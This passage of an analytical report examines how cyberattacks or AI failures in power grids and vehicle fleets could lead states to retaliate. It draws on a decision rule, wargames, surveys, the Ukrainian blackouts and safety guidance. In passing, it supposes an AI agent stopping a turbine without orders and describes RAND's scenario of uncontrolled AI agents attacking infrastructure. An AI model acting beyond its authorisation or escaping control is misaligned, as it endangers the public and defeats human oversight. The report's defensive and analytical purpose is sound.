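Acton's argument covers only nuclear forces and the systems that command them, including communications and early-warning sensors. Acton describes a nuclear-armed state that finds an intruder in those systems when it is already in a crisis or a conventional war. The intruder may only be spying, the malware may have spread from an ordinary military network, or a third country may be responsible. But if the state fears that it is about to lose the ability to launch its weapons, it has a reason to use them first, or at least to threaten to. It might also disperse its mobile missiles or let lower-ranking officers order a launch, either of which makes a later mistake more dangerous.

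The United States does not currently fear losing its nuclear forces this way, but Acton thinks it could still misread an intrusion. If it wrongly believed that Russia was attacking its early-warning system, it might expect a nuclear strike to follow. Its declared policy in 2020 allowed a nuclear response to a non-nuclear attack on such systems.

Some of this applies to any computer network. A power company can also mistake spying for sabotage, be hit by malware meant for someone else or blame the wrong intruder. The pressure to act first is weaker, however, because a government that loses a city's electricity or robotaxis for a day can still retaliate next month. A civilian blackout is also not an obvious warning of a nuclear launch, though it would be more alarming if it cut power to a military command centre as well. Acton judges the cyber risks outside nuclear systems to be real but less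 serious.

The nuclear argument is uncertain. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* argues that too much of the research rests on "unfounded hypotheses" about what cyberattacks can do and how leaders would react. It still says inadvertent escalation would be most likely when an attack distorts leaders' understanding of events. False meter readings mislead grid operators, but a head of government would usually have other sources of information.

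### A rule for deciding whether to retaliate

Suppose a government thinks that a particular state is guilty with probability p. Let L_w be the cost of retaliating against the wrong party, and L_u the cost of leaving a guilty one unanswered. Retaliation then has an expected cost of (1 − p)L_w, and doing nothing has an expected cost of pL_u. Retaliation is the cheaper choice when

p > L_w / (L_w + L_u).

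The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* derives the same rule for courts. If convicting an innocent person is nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the court should be at least 90% sure before it convicts. If the two mistakes are equally bad, as they may be in a civil case, the court only needs to be more than 50% sure.

For a government with L_w = 9, the threshold for retaliating is 0.9 when L_u = 1 and 0.6 when L_u = 6. Fear of a second attack could be enough to raise L_u from 1 to 6. Suppose that failing to respond would mean a loss of 1 in credibility. If there is also a 50% chance that the culprit will attack again and do damage of 10, and retaliation would prevent this, L_u rises to 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 6. A government that is 70% sure of the culprit would hold back in the first case and retaliate in the second, with no new evidence about who did it. A crisis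 can also raise p, because the same suspicious login is then stronger evidence of an attack.

The probability p has to account for the possibility of an accident as well as the possibility of blaming the wrong culprit. Suppose analysts are 80% sure that a blackout was an attack and, if it was, 70% sure that the rival carried it out. Then p is 0.8 × 0.7, or 56%, which is below the 60% threshold. Leaders who had stopped considering an accident would use 70% and retaliate. Immature AI can prevent investigators from determining whether the blackout was an accident.

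### What the rule leaves out

The rule assumes that retaliating against the guilty party causes no loss. If it would start a fight that causes a loss of R, the threshold becomes L_w / (L_w + L_u − R). With L_w = 9, L_u = 6 and R = 3, the threshold rises from 60% to 75%. If R is at least as large as L_u, retaliation is never worthwhile, however strong the evidence.

Governments can also choose responses between doing nothing and using force, such as sanctions. Suppose sanctions lead to a loss of 2 if the target is innocent, and the same loss if it is guilty, because they are a weaker response than force. With L_w = 9 and L_u = 6, sanctions are the best choice when p is between 33% and 78%. A government that would have used force at 61% if the only alternative were doing nothing would now need to be more than 78% sure.

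Waiting can be better than retaliating immediately. At p = 70%, immediate retaliation has an expected loss of 0.3 × 9 = 2.7. If a month's investigation would establish who was responsible, and the only options were to use force or do nothing, waiting would be worthwhile as long as the delay caused a loss of less than 2.7. The delay might cause a greater loss if leaders expected another attack that month.

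Leaders won't know most of these numbers. Lin notes that the damage from a cyberattack can stay unclear for some time, while leaders feel intense pressure to "do something". If they assume the worst about the damage, they will overestimate L_u and set the threshold too low.

### Hiding behind a likelier suspect

Attackers can anticipate how a government will decide. Baliga and colleagues built a mathematical model with several potential attackers and one defender, who sees imperfect evidence and follows a rule equivalent to the one above. In their model, when one attacker becomes more aggressive, the others do too.

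For example, suppose two states, A and B, attack equally often, and investigators find a clue that is four times as likely to appear if B is responsible. The probability that B is guilty is then 80%, so a government that retaliates above 60% would strike back. If A starts attacking four times as often as B, the same clue implies only a 50% probability that B is guilty, and the government doesn't retaliate. B can therefore attack with less fear of retaliation, and as B attacks more, A becomes less suspect in turn. In practice, attackers also seem to look for likelier suspects to blame. Besides the North Korean clues planted in Olympic Destroyer, Baliga and colleagues cite Russian hackers who used Iranian tools in the Middle East.

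Better evidence can also weaken deterrence in this model. Suppose American investigators discover a piece of code that only North Korea uses. Attacks that contain the code become easy to attribute, but an attack from a North Korean server without it now looks less like North Korea's work, so the United States may no longer retaliate. This result depends on attackers knowing roughly how good the defender's evidence is. If investigators keep the discovery secret, it can only help them.

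### How doubt can prevent retaliation

The rule also shows why doubt can lead to restraint. Suppose a government is certain that someone attacked its grid, but puts the probability that it was state A at 45%, state B at 30% and state C at 25%. None of these probabilities reaches even the lower threshold of 60%. Baliga and colleagues found that a government that can commit itself in advance may do best to promise less retaliation after especially ambiguous attacks. Acton worries about mistaken blame, but accepts that leaders who know they might be wrong may respond less forcefully.

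Doubt about the attacker can also make escalation less likely. According to a reader's notes on the book *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace*, slow attribution gives leaders "breathing room" in which the pressure to retaliate falls and diplomats can work. By the same account, fast and confident attribution leaves less time and makes deliberate escalation more likely, though the book considers such escalation rare in either case.

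Public doubt about who carried out an attack can be useful even to a government that knows. When Israel destroyed a nuclear facility that Syria was building, Syria did not immediately acknowledge the attack, let alone blame Israel. When China stopped exporting rare earths to Japan to secure the release of a fishing boat captain, Japan did not accuse China directly. *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame* (Edwards, Furnas and colleagues, 2017) uses these cases to show that silence can be rational. A government that names its attacker looks weak if it then does nothing, but may start a larger conflict if it retaliates.

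In their model, inaction harms a government at least as much when it knows who the attacker is as when it doesn't, because people ask why a powerful country won't respond to a known culprit. As long as the public is unsure, leaders can avoid promising a response that they would then have to deliver, and the attacker can stop without seeming to give in to a threat. A government therefore has the most freedom to hold back when it knows the culprit but its public doesn't, and much less when it is unsure but its public has already decided who is to blame.

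History also gives some reason to expect restraint. *Wars Are Not Accidents*, from the MIT Center for International Studies, argues that truly inadvertent wars are rare and that few conflicts have begun without policymakers' authorisation. This is a good reason to doubt that a faulty grid model could start a war by itself. It is weaker evidence against the risk that leaders authorise retaliation because they are wrong about who attacked them.

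If doubt about who attacked stops a government from retaliating, other states may conclude that they can attack without being punished. Brake warns that a failure to attribute an attack can weaken deterrence and allies' trust in American promises. Even if doubt makes a single incident less likely to escalate, it may therefore lead to further incidents.

### When each effect should dominate

Healey and Jervis (2020) argue in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* that the effect of cyber operations depends on the geopolitical situation. States may use them as a "pressure release", because other states find them less threatening than military force when they are temporary, covert and cause no casualties. When crises are frequent, states are less willing to accept an intrusion as a milder alternative to force. In an acute crisis, when war already seems likely,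 Healey and Jervis expect states to be tempted to use cyber weapons early, because these are thought to work best as a surprise.

The same reasoning suggests when doubt about the attacker should restrain leaders and when it should push them towards retaliation.

| Condition | Doubt should restrain if | Doubt should escalate if |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time | Leaders can wait for the investigation | They expect another attack within days |
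| Suspects | Several are plausible | One rival seems obvious |
| Harm | The damage is temporary and nobody dies | People die or the damage lasts |
| Public opinion | Few people know about the incident, or they are unsure whom to blame | The public already blames a rival |
| Striking first | It brings little advantage | Waiting could cost a country its ability to fight |
| Possible responses | Leaders can use sanctions or private warnings | They believe that only force will work |

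An article in War on the Rocks similarly warns that accidents are most likely to escalate when states see an advantage in moving first and fear underreacting more than overreacting. In the decision rule, this fear means that L_u is high relative to L_w.

The effect of public opinion is harder to predict. The Stanford FSI essay argues that democracies are especially vulnerable to escalation because journalists and opposition politicians demand answers within hours, whereas authoritarian governments can keep an intrusion quiet. It adds that allies with a duty to defend the victim could draw more countries into the conflict. But Japan is a democracy, and it avoided accusing China over the rare earths. A citywide blackout is harder to hide than a stolen file, and public pressure probably depends at least as much on how visible the damage is as on the type of government.

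Almost every condition would favour restraint if a robotaxi fleet stopped for an evening in peacetime, while most would favour escalation if a country suffered repeated blackouts during a military standoff. The conditions tend to change together because a crisis gives leaders less time, makes one suspect stand out and makes a second attack more plausible. Immature AI adds to the danger mainly by slowing the investigation. In peacetime the extra weeks may help people calm down, but in a standoff leaders may have to decide how to respond before the investigation is finished.

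## What exercises, surveys and past attacks show about escalation

No government has had to respond to a failure of AI-controlled infrastructure that killed large numbers of people. To learn how leaders might behave, researchers run exercises where experts play out an invented crisis, survey people about invented attacks, and study how states responded to smaller, real attacks. In the exercises, doubt about who the attacker was usually made players more cautious. States also mostly held back after the real attacks, but doubt was probably not the main reason.

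### The CSIS wargames

*A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War* (Harding, Dickson and Pusztaszeri, 2025) describes three wargames at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Senior experts from government, industry, universities and think tanks played US cabinet members meeting after a destructive cyberattack. At the end of each game, the researchers asked the players whether the United States was at war.

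| Suspect | Attack | Deaths | Evidence about the attacker | Players who said "at war" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Russia | Winter blackouts in major US cities, as Russia prepares a new offensive in Ukraine | A few, indirectly | Two security companies disagree, and US intelligence has reached no conclusion | 6 of 10 |
| China | Poisoned drinking water in Chicago, as China blockades Taiwan | Tens | US agencies suspect a group in China, with low confidence | 9 of 11 |
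| Iran | Opened floodgates at the Hoover Dam, during fighting in the Middle East | Thousands | US intelligence blames Iran, with high confidence | 8 of 9 |

Doubt about who had attacked held players back most in the Russia game, and one player said the group had to "hurry up and wait". Some wanted to accuse Russia before the evidence was complete because they feared that waiting would invite another attack. Others asked how they could justify force to allies without being sure who was responsible.

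In the China game, one player warned against overreacting before the intelligence agencies knew more. But China was already moving against Taiwan, and the argument over who had poisoned the water soon faded. The players had no better technical evidence by then, but China had an obvious motive.

Players in the Iran game called for military strikes at once. They used the word "kinetic", military jargon for physical force, 20 times, compared with 6 times in the China game and twice in the Russia game.

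Certainty about the attacker may not explain the difference, because the Iran scenario also had by far the most deaths and the weakest opponent. Players in the other two games talked about avoiding a third world war. Those playing intelligence chiefs in the Russia game also said that a cyberattack on Russian infrastructure would take weeks to prepare, so the group had fewer ways to respond quickly. Harding and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate these causes, and would like to run 30 to 40 more games that vary one factor at a time.

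The votes are also too few to support fine comparisons. In the Russia and China games together, 15 of 21 players said the country was at war. Even if the scenario had made no difference to their answers, randomly splitting the players between the games would have given the Russia game six or fewer yes votes about 27% of the time.

Before each discussion, the players privately chose responses from numbered lists that ran from mild to severe. The average cyber response was 6 against Iran (physical destruction that might kill people), 5.5 against China and 4 against Russia. The average military response was about 5 against China (harassing ships and other assets) and 3 against Russia (moving more forces into the region).

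The written answers didn't show that more deaths produced stronger responses outside cyberspace, although the researchers had expected this. Players chose stronger non-cyber responses against Iran than against Russia, but their responses against Iran and China did not differ meaningfully. Their enthusiasm for striking Iran was therefore much clearer in the discussion than in their written answers, perhaps because they talked one another into a harder line.

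Most players in all three games said that the attacker's intent didn't matter. If a government's AI agent stopped a turbine without orders, the victim might therefore retaliate even if it believed that the shutdown was a mistake.

The design may also have understated the effect of doubt. The published Russia scenario first states that Russian military intelligence launched the attack, then lists the uncertain facts available to the policymakers, so players who read all of it had to pretend not to know who was responsible.

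None of the three scenarios turned out to be an accident. The Chicago scenario, in which hackers raise the level of lye in drinking water, closely resembles the supposed attack on Oldsmar, which was probably an employee's mistake. A more realistic test would sometimes include an accident that looks like an attack, to see whether players ask if it was one.

### RAND's unattributed attack

RAND, another American think tank, ran an exercise closer to the subject of AI in infrastructure. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of the same scenario, which began in spring 2025. A cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems kills 26 people in Los Angeles and causes disruption across the country. Nobody knows who is responsible until a week later, when investigators establish that AI agents outside anyone's control carried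 out the attack and are spreading around the world.

Across the four groups, 50 participants played the president's senior security advisers. Seven were current or former senior officials, ten were current or former government staff, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. One group had 11 analysts among its 12 participants, while another consisted entirely of people with government experience.

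What the participants wanted to do in the first week depended on whom they suspected.

| Suspected source | Preferred response |
| --- | --- |
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and prepare to block Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably including China |
| A rogue AI agent | Cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks and stop the agent from spreading |

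The United States can't easily mobilise against China and ask for its help at the same time. Suppose the advisers think there is a 50% chance that China was responsible, a 30% chance that it was a rogue agent and a 20% chance that it was terrorists. Mobilising against China would target the most likely suspect, but there would be a 50% chance of antagonising a country whose cooperation the United States needed. The possible loss of that cooperation raises L_w, the harm from retaliating against the wrong party in the earlier decision rule, and so strengthens the case for waiting.

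Doubt about whether more attacks were coming had the opposite effect. Participants said it would lead them to favour more aggressive responses and preventive measures, even disruptive ones. An unexplained failure creates both kinds of doubt. If a government doesn't know why a fleet of vehicles crashed, it doesn't know whom to punish or whether it will happen again.

The participants looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible for the attack. They suggested defending critical infrastructure and military communications better, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous vehicles and robots. They also wanted a quick way to tell whether an AI agent had attacked by accident or on purpose.

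Smith and colleagues designed the exercise to find out what officials would need in such a crisis, and they do not report how many participants favoured each response. All four groups received essentially the same scenario, so there was no comparison group that knew the attacker's identity from the start. The AI in the scenario was a capable attacker, and no group faced an immature model that had failed, although such a failure could look much the same on the first day.

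European officials had a similar difficulty when simulating a less dramatic crisis. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials. In the scenario, criminals were using a government-backed AI model for cyberattacks. The officials had no agreed threshold for calling this a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it.

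### When players know who attacked

In a July 2017 war game, by contrast, the US Naval War College told players who the attacker was. *Navy–Private Sector Critical Infrastructure War Game* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2017) describes the game's 66 planned cyberattacks on 14 sectors, half by an invented state without nuclear weapons and half by an invented extremist group. About 125 people took part over two days, including executives from power companies, airlines and banks, and local, state and federal officials.

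The companies and local governments rarely asked for retaliation, even when they were certain who the attacker was. Only 1% of their actions were requests for retaliation, while 67% were internal measures or public statements. Even after attacks that killed people, only 3% were requests for retaliation. This is weak evidence of restraint, because power companies and mayors don't normally decide whether to go to war.

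The federal players, whose job included retaliation, behaved differently. They offered both cyber and conventional options without much prompting, and used more conventional military power on the day the attacker was a state. That fits the idea that knowing who attacked removes an obstacle to using force. But the researchers never ran the game with an unknown attacker and did not design it to study federal decisions.

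The game is more informative about which attacks people take seriously. In discussion, the players agreed that any death from a cyberattack made it a national security incident, but their actions changed clearly only after attacks with nuclear effects. In a survey after the first day, 46% of respondents said the size of the effect was the main reason an attack became a national security incident, and 23% said it was the attacker's identity. After the second day, the figures were 50% and 11%.

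Players were also more worried by failures that spread than by deaths confined to one place. On the first day, attacks on chemical plants killed six people and attacks on the energy sector killed four. More players counted the energy attacks as national security incidents, because a loss of power disrupts every other sector. On the second day, attacks on transport killed 12 people, but players mostly cited the decision to ground all flights. A common-mode failure in a grid or a vehicle fleet could therefore alarm a government even if it killed few people directly.

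### Games large enough to count

Some researchers now use much larger games as experiments. *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?* (Booth and Reddie, 2026) describes Tantalus, a game that 1,090 people played in 394 sessions. Each player secretly picks an action, then sees any threats from the other players. If a threat is relevant to the planned action, the player can change the action. Researchers can therefore see which attacks players would have carried out if they had not been threatened, which is almost never possible in real life.

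Players planning a cyberattack were as likely to back down as those planning a conventional attack. But players facing a possible cyberattack made threats much less often, as if they had accepted that it would happen anyway. Booth and Reddie conclude that governments may be neglecting a form of deterrence that works.

Hundreds of sessions can reveal differences that could not be detected in three CSIS games, but the players still don't risk their careers or anyone's life. The published results also concern threats made before an attack, when the threatened player is known, whereas a government that has just lost its grid may not know whom to threaten.

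### What the public would support

Surveys can isolate the effect of doubt more cheaply. Researchers write several versions of a news story or scenario that differ in one detail, such as whether hackers or bombs caused the damage, and give each respondent one at random. If the groups are large enough, a difference in their answers must come from that detail.

Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider found in 2019 that people were less willing to support retaliation after a cyberattack than after a physical attack with the same effects. This suggests that the public distinguishes between hacking and bombing, which gives leaders some room not to retaliate if hackers take down a power grid.

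Hedgecock and Sukin (2023), in *Responding to Uncertainty*, reached a different conclusion. In their experiment, support for retaliation was high whatever the scale of the attack. Support depended most on how covert the attack was, which they defined by how certain investigators were about the attacker's identity and when they established it. If they are right, attribution matters more to the public than whether the attacker used code or explosives.

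Any special tolerance people have for cyberattacks probably weakens when the attacks kill. Hedgecock and Sukin cite two earlier studies in which people supported retaliation after cyberattacks with casualties. In one of them, *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation* (Shandler, Gross and colleagues, 2021), 2,028 people in several countries watched television news reports of cyber and conventional terror attacks.

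Jardine, Porter and Shandler (2024), in *Cyberattacks and public opinion*, found that when people are unsure who carried out an attack, they fall back on their existing opinion of the suspected country. They give an ally the benefit of the doubt more readily than a rival. Public doubt about who was responsible may therefore protect an ally such as France from retaliation by the United States much better than it protects a rival such as Iran.

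### An experiment with 735 cadets

Most of these surveys asked the general public, whose opinions affect leaders only indirectly. Sukin and Hedgecock (2026), in *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone*, surveyed 735 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. Each cadet read about an attack in Somalia that killed or injured four American soldiers and eight civilians. The attack was either armed or cyber, and the attacker was the Iranian army, insurgents sponsored by Iran, or insurgents with no named sponsor. The cadets then chose between armed force, a cyberattack, sanctions and no response.

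The study concerns deniability, which isn't quite the same as doubt, since a state can deny an attack that everyone knows it carried out. Cyberattacks and attacks by insurgents are easier to deny than an assault by a uniformed army. Sukin and Hedgecock found that the cadets were more likely to escalate after a deniable attack but chose milder retaliation.

The way the researchers defined escalation may explain part of the first effect. They counted an armed response to a cyberattack as escalation, but an armed response to an armed attack as proportional. Suppose 40% of cadets always wanted an armed strike on the attacker, whatever they had read. They would all count as escalating after a cyberattack, but none would after an armed attack by the Iranian army. Deniable attacks would then appear more escalatory even though the cadets' preferences were the same. The finding that retaliation was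 milder largely avoids this problem, because the intensity of a strike doesn't depend on which attack came before it.

The sample is big enough to detect only fairly large effects. About 122 cadets read each of the six versions of the story, so the margin of error for a difference between two versions can be as high as 12 percentage points. Comparing all the cyber versions with all the armed ones reduces it to about 7 points.

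Of the 245 cadets who read about insurgents with no named sponsor, 141 guessed that a state was behind the group. Iran was the most common guess, with 44, followed by China with 29 and Russia with 20. After a blackout, military officers might likewise have already decided which foreign state was responsible, even if their government found no evidence that one was involved.

Earlier work found more restraint. The Monkey Cage's *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018) reported on crisis games and a survey of 800 people recruited online. About 52% chose to de-escalate, 30% preferred a minor diplomatic or economic escalation, and 18% wanted offensive action that would escalate the crisis. Jensen and Valeriano (2019), in *What do we know about cyber escalation?*, concluded from simulations and surveys that cyber operations can even offer leaders a way out of a crisis by letting them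 respond without military force.

The Atlantic Council, which published Jensen and Valeriano's brief, later published an essay that disagreed with it. *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?* points out that no two nuclear-armed rivals of similar strength have ever used cyber operations against each other in a military crisis. It argues that academic research gives no basis for confidence about what would happen if they did.

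### The attacks on Ukraine's grid

The best-known blackouts caused by hackers happened in Ukraine. On 23 December 2015, attackers opened circuit breakers at three regional power companies, and about 225,000 customers lost electricity for up to six hours. Staff restored power by driving to substations and closing the breakers by hand. Almost a year later, malware automatically opened breakers at a transmission substation near Kyiv and cut power to part of the city for about an hour.

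Ukraine's security service blamed Russia within days of the 2015 attack, but other governments were slower. An American team travelled to Ukraine to investigate, but the US government's technical alert of February 2016 did not identify the attacker. In October 2020, almost five years after the first blackout, the US brought charges over Sandworm's attacks, including both blackouts.

In April 2022, two months after Russia invaded Ukraine, defenders stopped a cyberattack on a Ukrainian power company. Ukrainian officials said the attack could have affected two million people. In October, hackers caused a blackout during a wave of missile strikes on Ukrainian cities and power stations. The security company Mandiant attributed the blackout to the hacking group Sandworm in November 2023, but did not say how many customers had lost power.

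None of these attacks led to a separate war or a known military response aimed at the hackers. But Russia and Ukraine were already fighting. By 2015 Russia had annexed Crimea and was supporting separatists in eastern Ukraine, and by October 2022 the two armies were fighting a full-scale war. Nobody could identify one more Ukrainian strike as retaliation for a hacked substation, so the October blackout provides almost no evidence about whether states hold back after a cyberattack.

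### Why states held back

Attacks on energy systems outside a war are more useful for judging restraint, and the two clearest cases are recent.

| Attack | Harm to customers | Who was blamed | Government response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ukraine, December 2015 | About 225,000 lost power for hours | Russia, by Ukraine within days | No known military response; US criminal charges in 2020 |
| Ukraine, December 2016 | Part of Kyiv lost power for about an hour | Russia, by Ukraine | No known military response; US criminal charges in 2020 |
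| Poland, December 2025 | None lost heat or power | Russia, by Britain and the EU after 196 days | British and EU sanctions |
| Britain, July 2026 | None lost power | Iran-linked hackers, by the press | No formal accusation; new security advice |

Doubt about who was responsible may help explain the British response, since the government hasn't formally blamed anyone. It explains the Polish case less well, because Poland's allies were sure enough to blame Russia publicly but went no further than sanctions. Sukin and Hedgecock report that Yehonatan Abramson and Gil Baram found something similar in the Persian Gulf, where governments used face-saving ways to ease tensions after cyberattacks even when they were confident who had attacked them.

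Other researchers give doubt a larger role. Kaminska (2021), in *Restraint under conditions of uncertainty*, uses it to explain why the United States tolerates cyberattacks. Both views may be right, because a government can be sure who attacked it but unsure what the attacker intended or how the attacker would react to retaliation.

Limited damage could explain the restraint in every case in the table. Nobody is known to have died in any of these four attacks, and a government that bombed a foreign base over an hour-long power cut would have had little support. This is probably the most important reason for the restraint, but the record can't prove it because it includes no attack with heavy casualties for comparison.

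Fear of retaliation may also explain restraint. Players in the CSIS games treated Russia's nuclear weapons as a strong reason to avoid using force against it. War on the Rocks notes that attackers may fear retaliation too. They keep their operations below a certain level and their rivals come to expect this, so both sides benefit from an unwritten limit.

Past cyberattacks have also rarely led to escalation. Schneider and colleagues cite an analysis of ten years of known incidents up to 2017, which found almost no significant state responses. When Iranian hackers wiped more than 30,000 computers at Saudi Arabia's state oil company, the attack did not lead to fighting between the two countries. Marks (2019), in *The Cybersecurity 202*, reported two further studies that found states very rarely escalate a cyber conflict, let alone turn it into a conventional one.

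The danger can grow even when restraint follows each attack. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* lists the Ukrainian blackouts as part of a two-decade rise in cyber aggression, which it compares to a ratchet.

### Why the record says little about a deadly failure

Even for attacks like these, the number of cases is small. If each of the four attacks in the table had an independent 50% chance of leading to military retaliation, there would still be about a 6% chance that none of them did. A hundred similar attacks without retaliation would be much stronger evidence, because even a 3% chance per attack would lead to at least one retaliation 95% of the time.

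The deeper problem is that attackers choose what to attack, and more cases wouldn't solve it. A state that wants to avoid war will pick a target and method it expects the victim to tolerate. Past attacks may therefore have led to restraint because the attackers planned them that way. The rate of escalation among these attacks is a poor guide to how a victim would respond if the attacker misjudged the damage.

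It tells us even less about an accident. If a faulty update made a fleet of freight trucks crash, or a learned controller blacked out a region in midwinter, nobody would have limited the deaths to what a rival would tolerate. The accident could also happen at a dangerous time, such as during a military standoff.

None of these published exercises combined thousands of deaths with real doubt about whether there had been an attack. The Iran game at CSIS offers the closest evidence on a failure of that size, but its nine players knew who had attacked them.

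## Reducing the vulnerabilities and the risk of misjudgement

Engineers already know many ways to prevent a model from causing a disaster when it is faulty or receives deceptive inputs. Convincing a suspicious rival state that a disaster was an accident is harder, because governments would have to share information they prefer to keep secret.

### The joint guidance of December 2025

The guidance CISA and its partner agencies published in December 2025 is the most detailed official advice on AI in operational technology. Its four principles are that operators should understand the risks of AI, decide whether a particular task needs it, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and ways to fail safely.

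An operator should start by asking whether an established technology would meet its needs. In an invented example, a utility wants 30 days' warning of generator failures. Before choosing a tool, it writes down its criteria for success, including 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs. It also sets limits, such as requiring that false alarms be rare.

The firmest advice is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. They can produce plausible but false information, and an operator who acts on it may damage equipment. A utility could still use one to summarise maintenance records, although a misleading summary could also affect a safety decision.

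CISA prefers designs in which the plant sends data to the model but the model has no lasting connection back into the plant. It also wants operators to negotiate contracts that require suppliers to disclose any AI in their products and let operators switch it off. Suppliers should warn customers if they discover that a model can give bad advice.

Operators should keep timestamped logs of a model's inputs and outputs, and record its actions under a separate identity so that nobody confuses them with a person's. These records would help investigators tell an attack from an accident. Operators' incident plans should cover both attacks on the AI and ordinary AI failures, and explain how to bypass the model.

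All of this is voluntary. CISA also acknowledges that international AI standards were mostly designed for office systems and that tools for explaining a model's decisions may not be good enough for industrial plants.

### From a recommendation to manual control

Suppose two power lines supply a town. Each can safely carry 100 megawatts and now carries 60. A model recommends disconnecting the first line tonight for a repair, because it forecasts that the town's demand will fall from 120 megawatts to 80. If demand stays at 120, the second line will be overloaded by 20%.

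A utility can prevent its AI model from operating circuit breakers and send the model's recommendations to a program that checks the inputs. If the temperature is outside the range in which the utility tested the model, the utility goes back to its older forecasting method. CISA advises operators to set such thresholds in advance.

Just before a switch recommended by the AI, a conventional program uses the latest meter readings to calculate the load the switch would put on the remaining line. If the result is 120 megawatts on a line rated for 100, the program blocks the switch. This check works the same way whether the bad recommendation came from an ordinary error, an adversarial example or a prompt injection.

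An operator then reviews the plan and can phone the substation to confirm a reading. If the switch still goes ahead, a relay on the second line measures the current there directly and disconnects the line before it overheats. The town loses power, but the line is undamaged. Staff turn off the model, reconnect the lines by hand and restore supply, much as Ukrainian crews did in 2015.

| Barrier | What it catches | What gets past it |
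| --- | --- | --- |
| No command access for the model | Any direct action by the model | Bad advice that people accept |
| Check on the inputs | Unfamiliar conditions and obviously faulty data | False data within the normal range |
| Independent calculation | Unsafe switching, whatever the reason for it | Meter readings that someone has falsified consistently |
| Operator's review | Plans that conflict with local knowledge or a second source | Errors that look routine or develop within seconds |
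| Local relay | Overloads that would damage the line | An intruder who has changed the relay's settings |
| Manual operation | Failures that would otherwise cause a long outage | The first minutes or hours of the outage |

Several barriers protect much better than one only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose the calculation, the operator and the relay each miss 10% of dangerous switching actions. If their failures are independent, only 0.1% get past all three. But if the operator relies on the same false readings as the calculation and misses exactly the same cases, 1% get through. A phone call to the substation may therefore add more protection than another program that reads the same data.

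### When human review fails

Some failures leave no time for review. In the earlier example of a region short of 300 megawatts, the frequency fell by about 0.19 hertz per second. Without reserves, it would drop from 50 hertz to 49 in little more than five seconds, and at 49 hertz European grids start disconnecting customers automatically. CISA advises caution with AI that controls equipment directly because a problem can grow before operators notice it.

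Even when they have enough time, people tend to stop checking a system that is nearly always right. If a model makes 50 recommendations a day and one in 1,000 is dangerous, an operator will see a dangerous one about every 20 days, after approving roughly 1,000 good ones. By then approval may have become a habit, and the operator may have lost the skill to run the plant without the model.

Frequent false alarms may lead operators to dismiss all alarms, including real ones. If one reading in 1,000 comes from a real fault, and a detector catches every fault but also flags 2% of normal readings, operators will see about 20 false alarms for each real one.

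A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 shows how human oversight can fail. An Uber test car struck Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across the road. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never correctly identified her as a pedestrian, and the safety driver was looking at a phone. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own software was driving, which removed an independent safeguard and left the company relying on a person with very little to do.

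Regular practice can help operators notice an AI system's mistakes. Airports project images of fake weapons onto X-ray screens to keep security staff alert, and a utility could similarly insert bad AI recommendations into training sessions. CISA recommends teaching staff to check a model's output against other evidence, including what they can see and hear at the plant.

A system also needs a safe default for when nobody answers. Leaving a power line connected may be safe, but the San Francisco blackout showed that leaving a robotaxi waiting in the road is not.

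### Vehicle rules

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) is the main international rule on vehicle cybersecurity. It applies to cars, buses, trucks and trailers with electronic controls, including the heavy vehicles that the US connected-vehicle rule leaves out. To sell a new type of vehicle, a manufacturer needs approval for that type and a security management certificate that lasts at most three years.

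The manufacturer must assess a long list of threats, protect the vehicle against them and test the protections. The list includes employees who abuse their access to servers, tampered software updates, false satellite-navigation messages and interference with sensors. The approval authority then tests a sample of the protections. After approval, the manufacturer must keep monitoring vehicles on the road and report at least once a year. It must also provide data that investigators can use to analyse an attack.

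The regulation sets stronger requirements for management than for measured performance. It requires "appropriate and sufficient testing" before approval but lets the manufacturer and the authority decide what that means for a learned model. It defines cybersecurity as protection from threats to electrical or electronic components. An attacker can use a printed sign to cause errors in a camera system while every component still works, so it is unclear how far the definition covers this kind of attack.

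The regulation also governs manufacturers and vehicle types, so it doesn't specify how many remote staff a robotaxi company needs in a blackout. It is binding only in countries that apply it, and the United States doesn't. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the changes under discussion in September 2026 included rules for vehicles built in several stages and arrangements for approval authorities.

A separate set of UN rules for driverless systems won approval in June 2026. According to *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026), manufacturers will need audited safety management, continuous monitoring and a device that records safety data. A driverless system must also drive at least as well as a competent human. A fleet could meet that standard in normal operation and still have a fault that stops all its cars at once.

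### North American grid rules

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory security standards for the high-voltage grid, and the US energy regulator, FERC, approves them. The standards rate each computer system by the damage its loss could do. As FERC has noted, most systems are rated low impact and face fewer requirements.

In March 2026, FERC (2026) approved 11 revised standards, which will become mandatory about two years later. They let utilities use virtual machines, which are software versions of physical computers. If a utility's equipment can't perform a required control, the utility can use an equally effective alternative. FERC worried that utilities would grant themselves this exception unnoticed, so it told NERC to set criteria and require reports. A sealed device with a built-in AI model might qualify for the exception.

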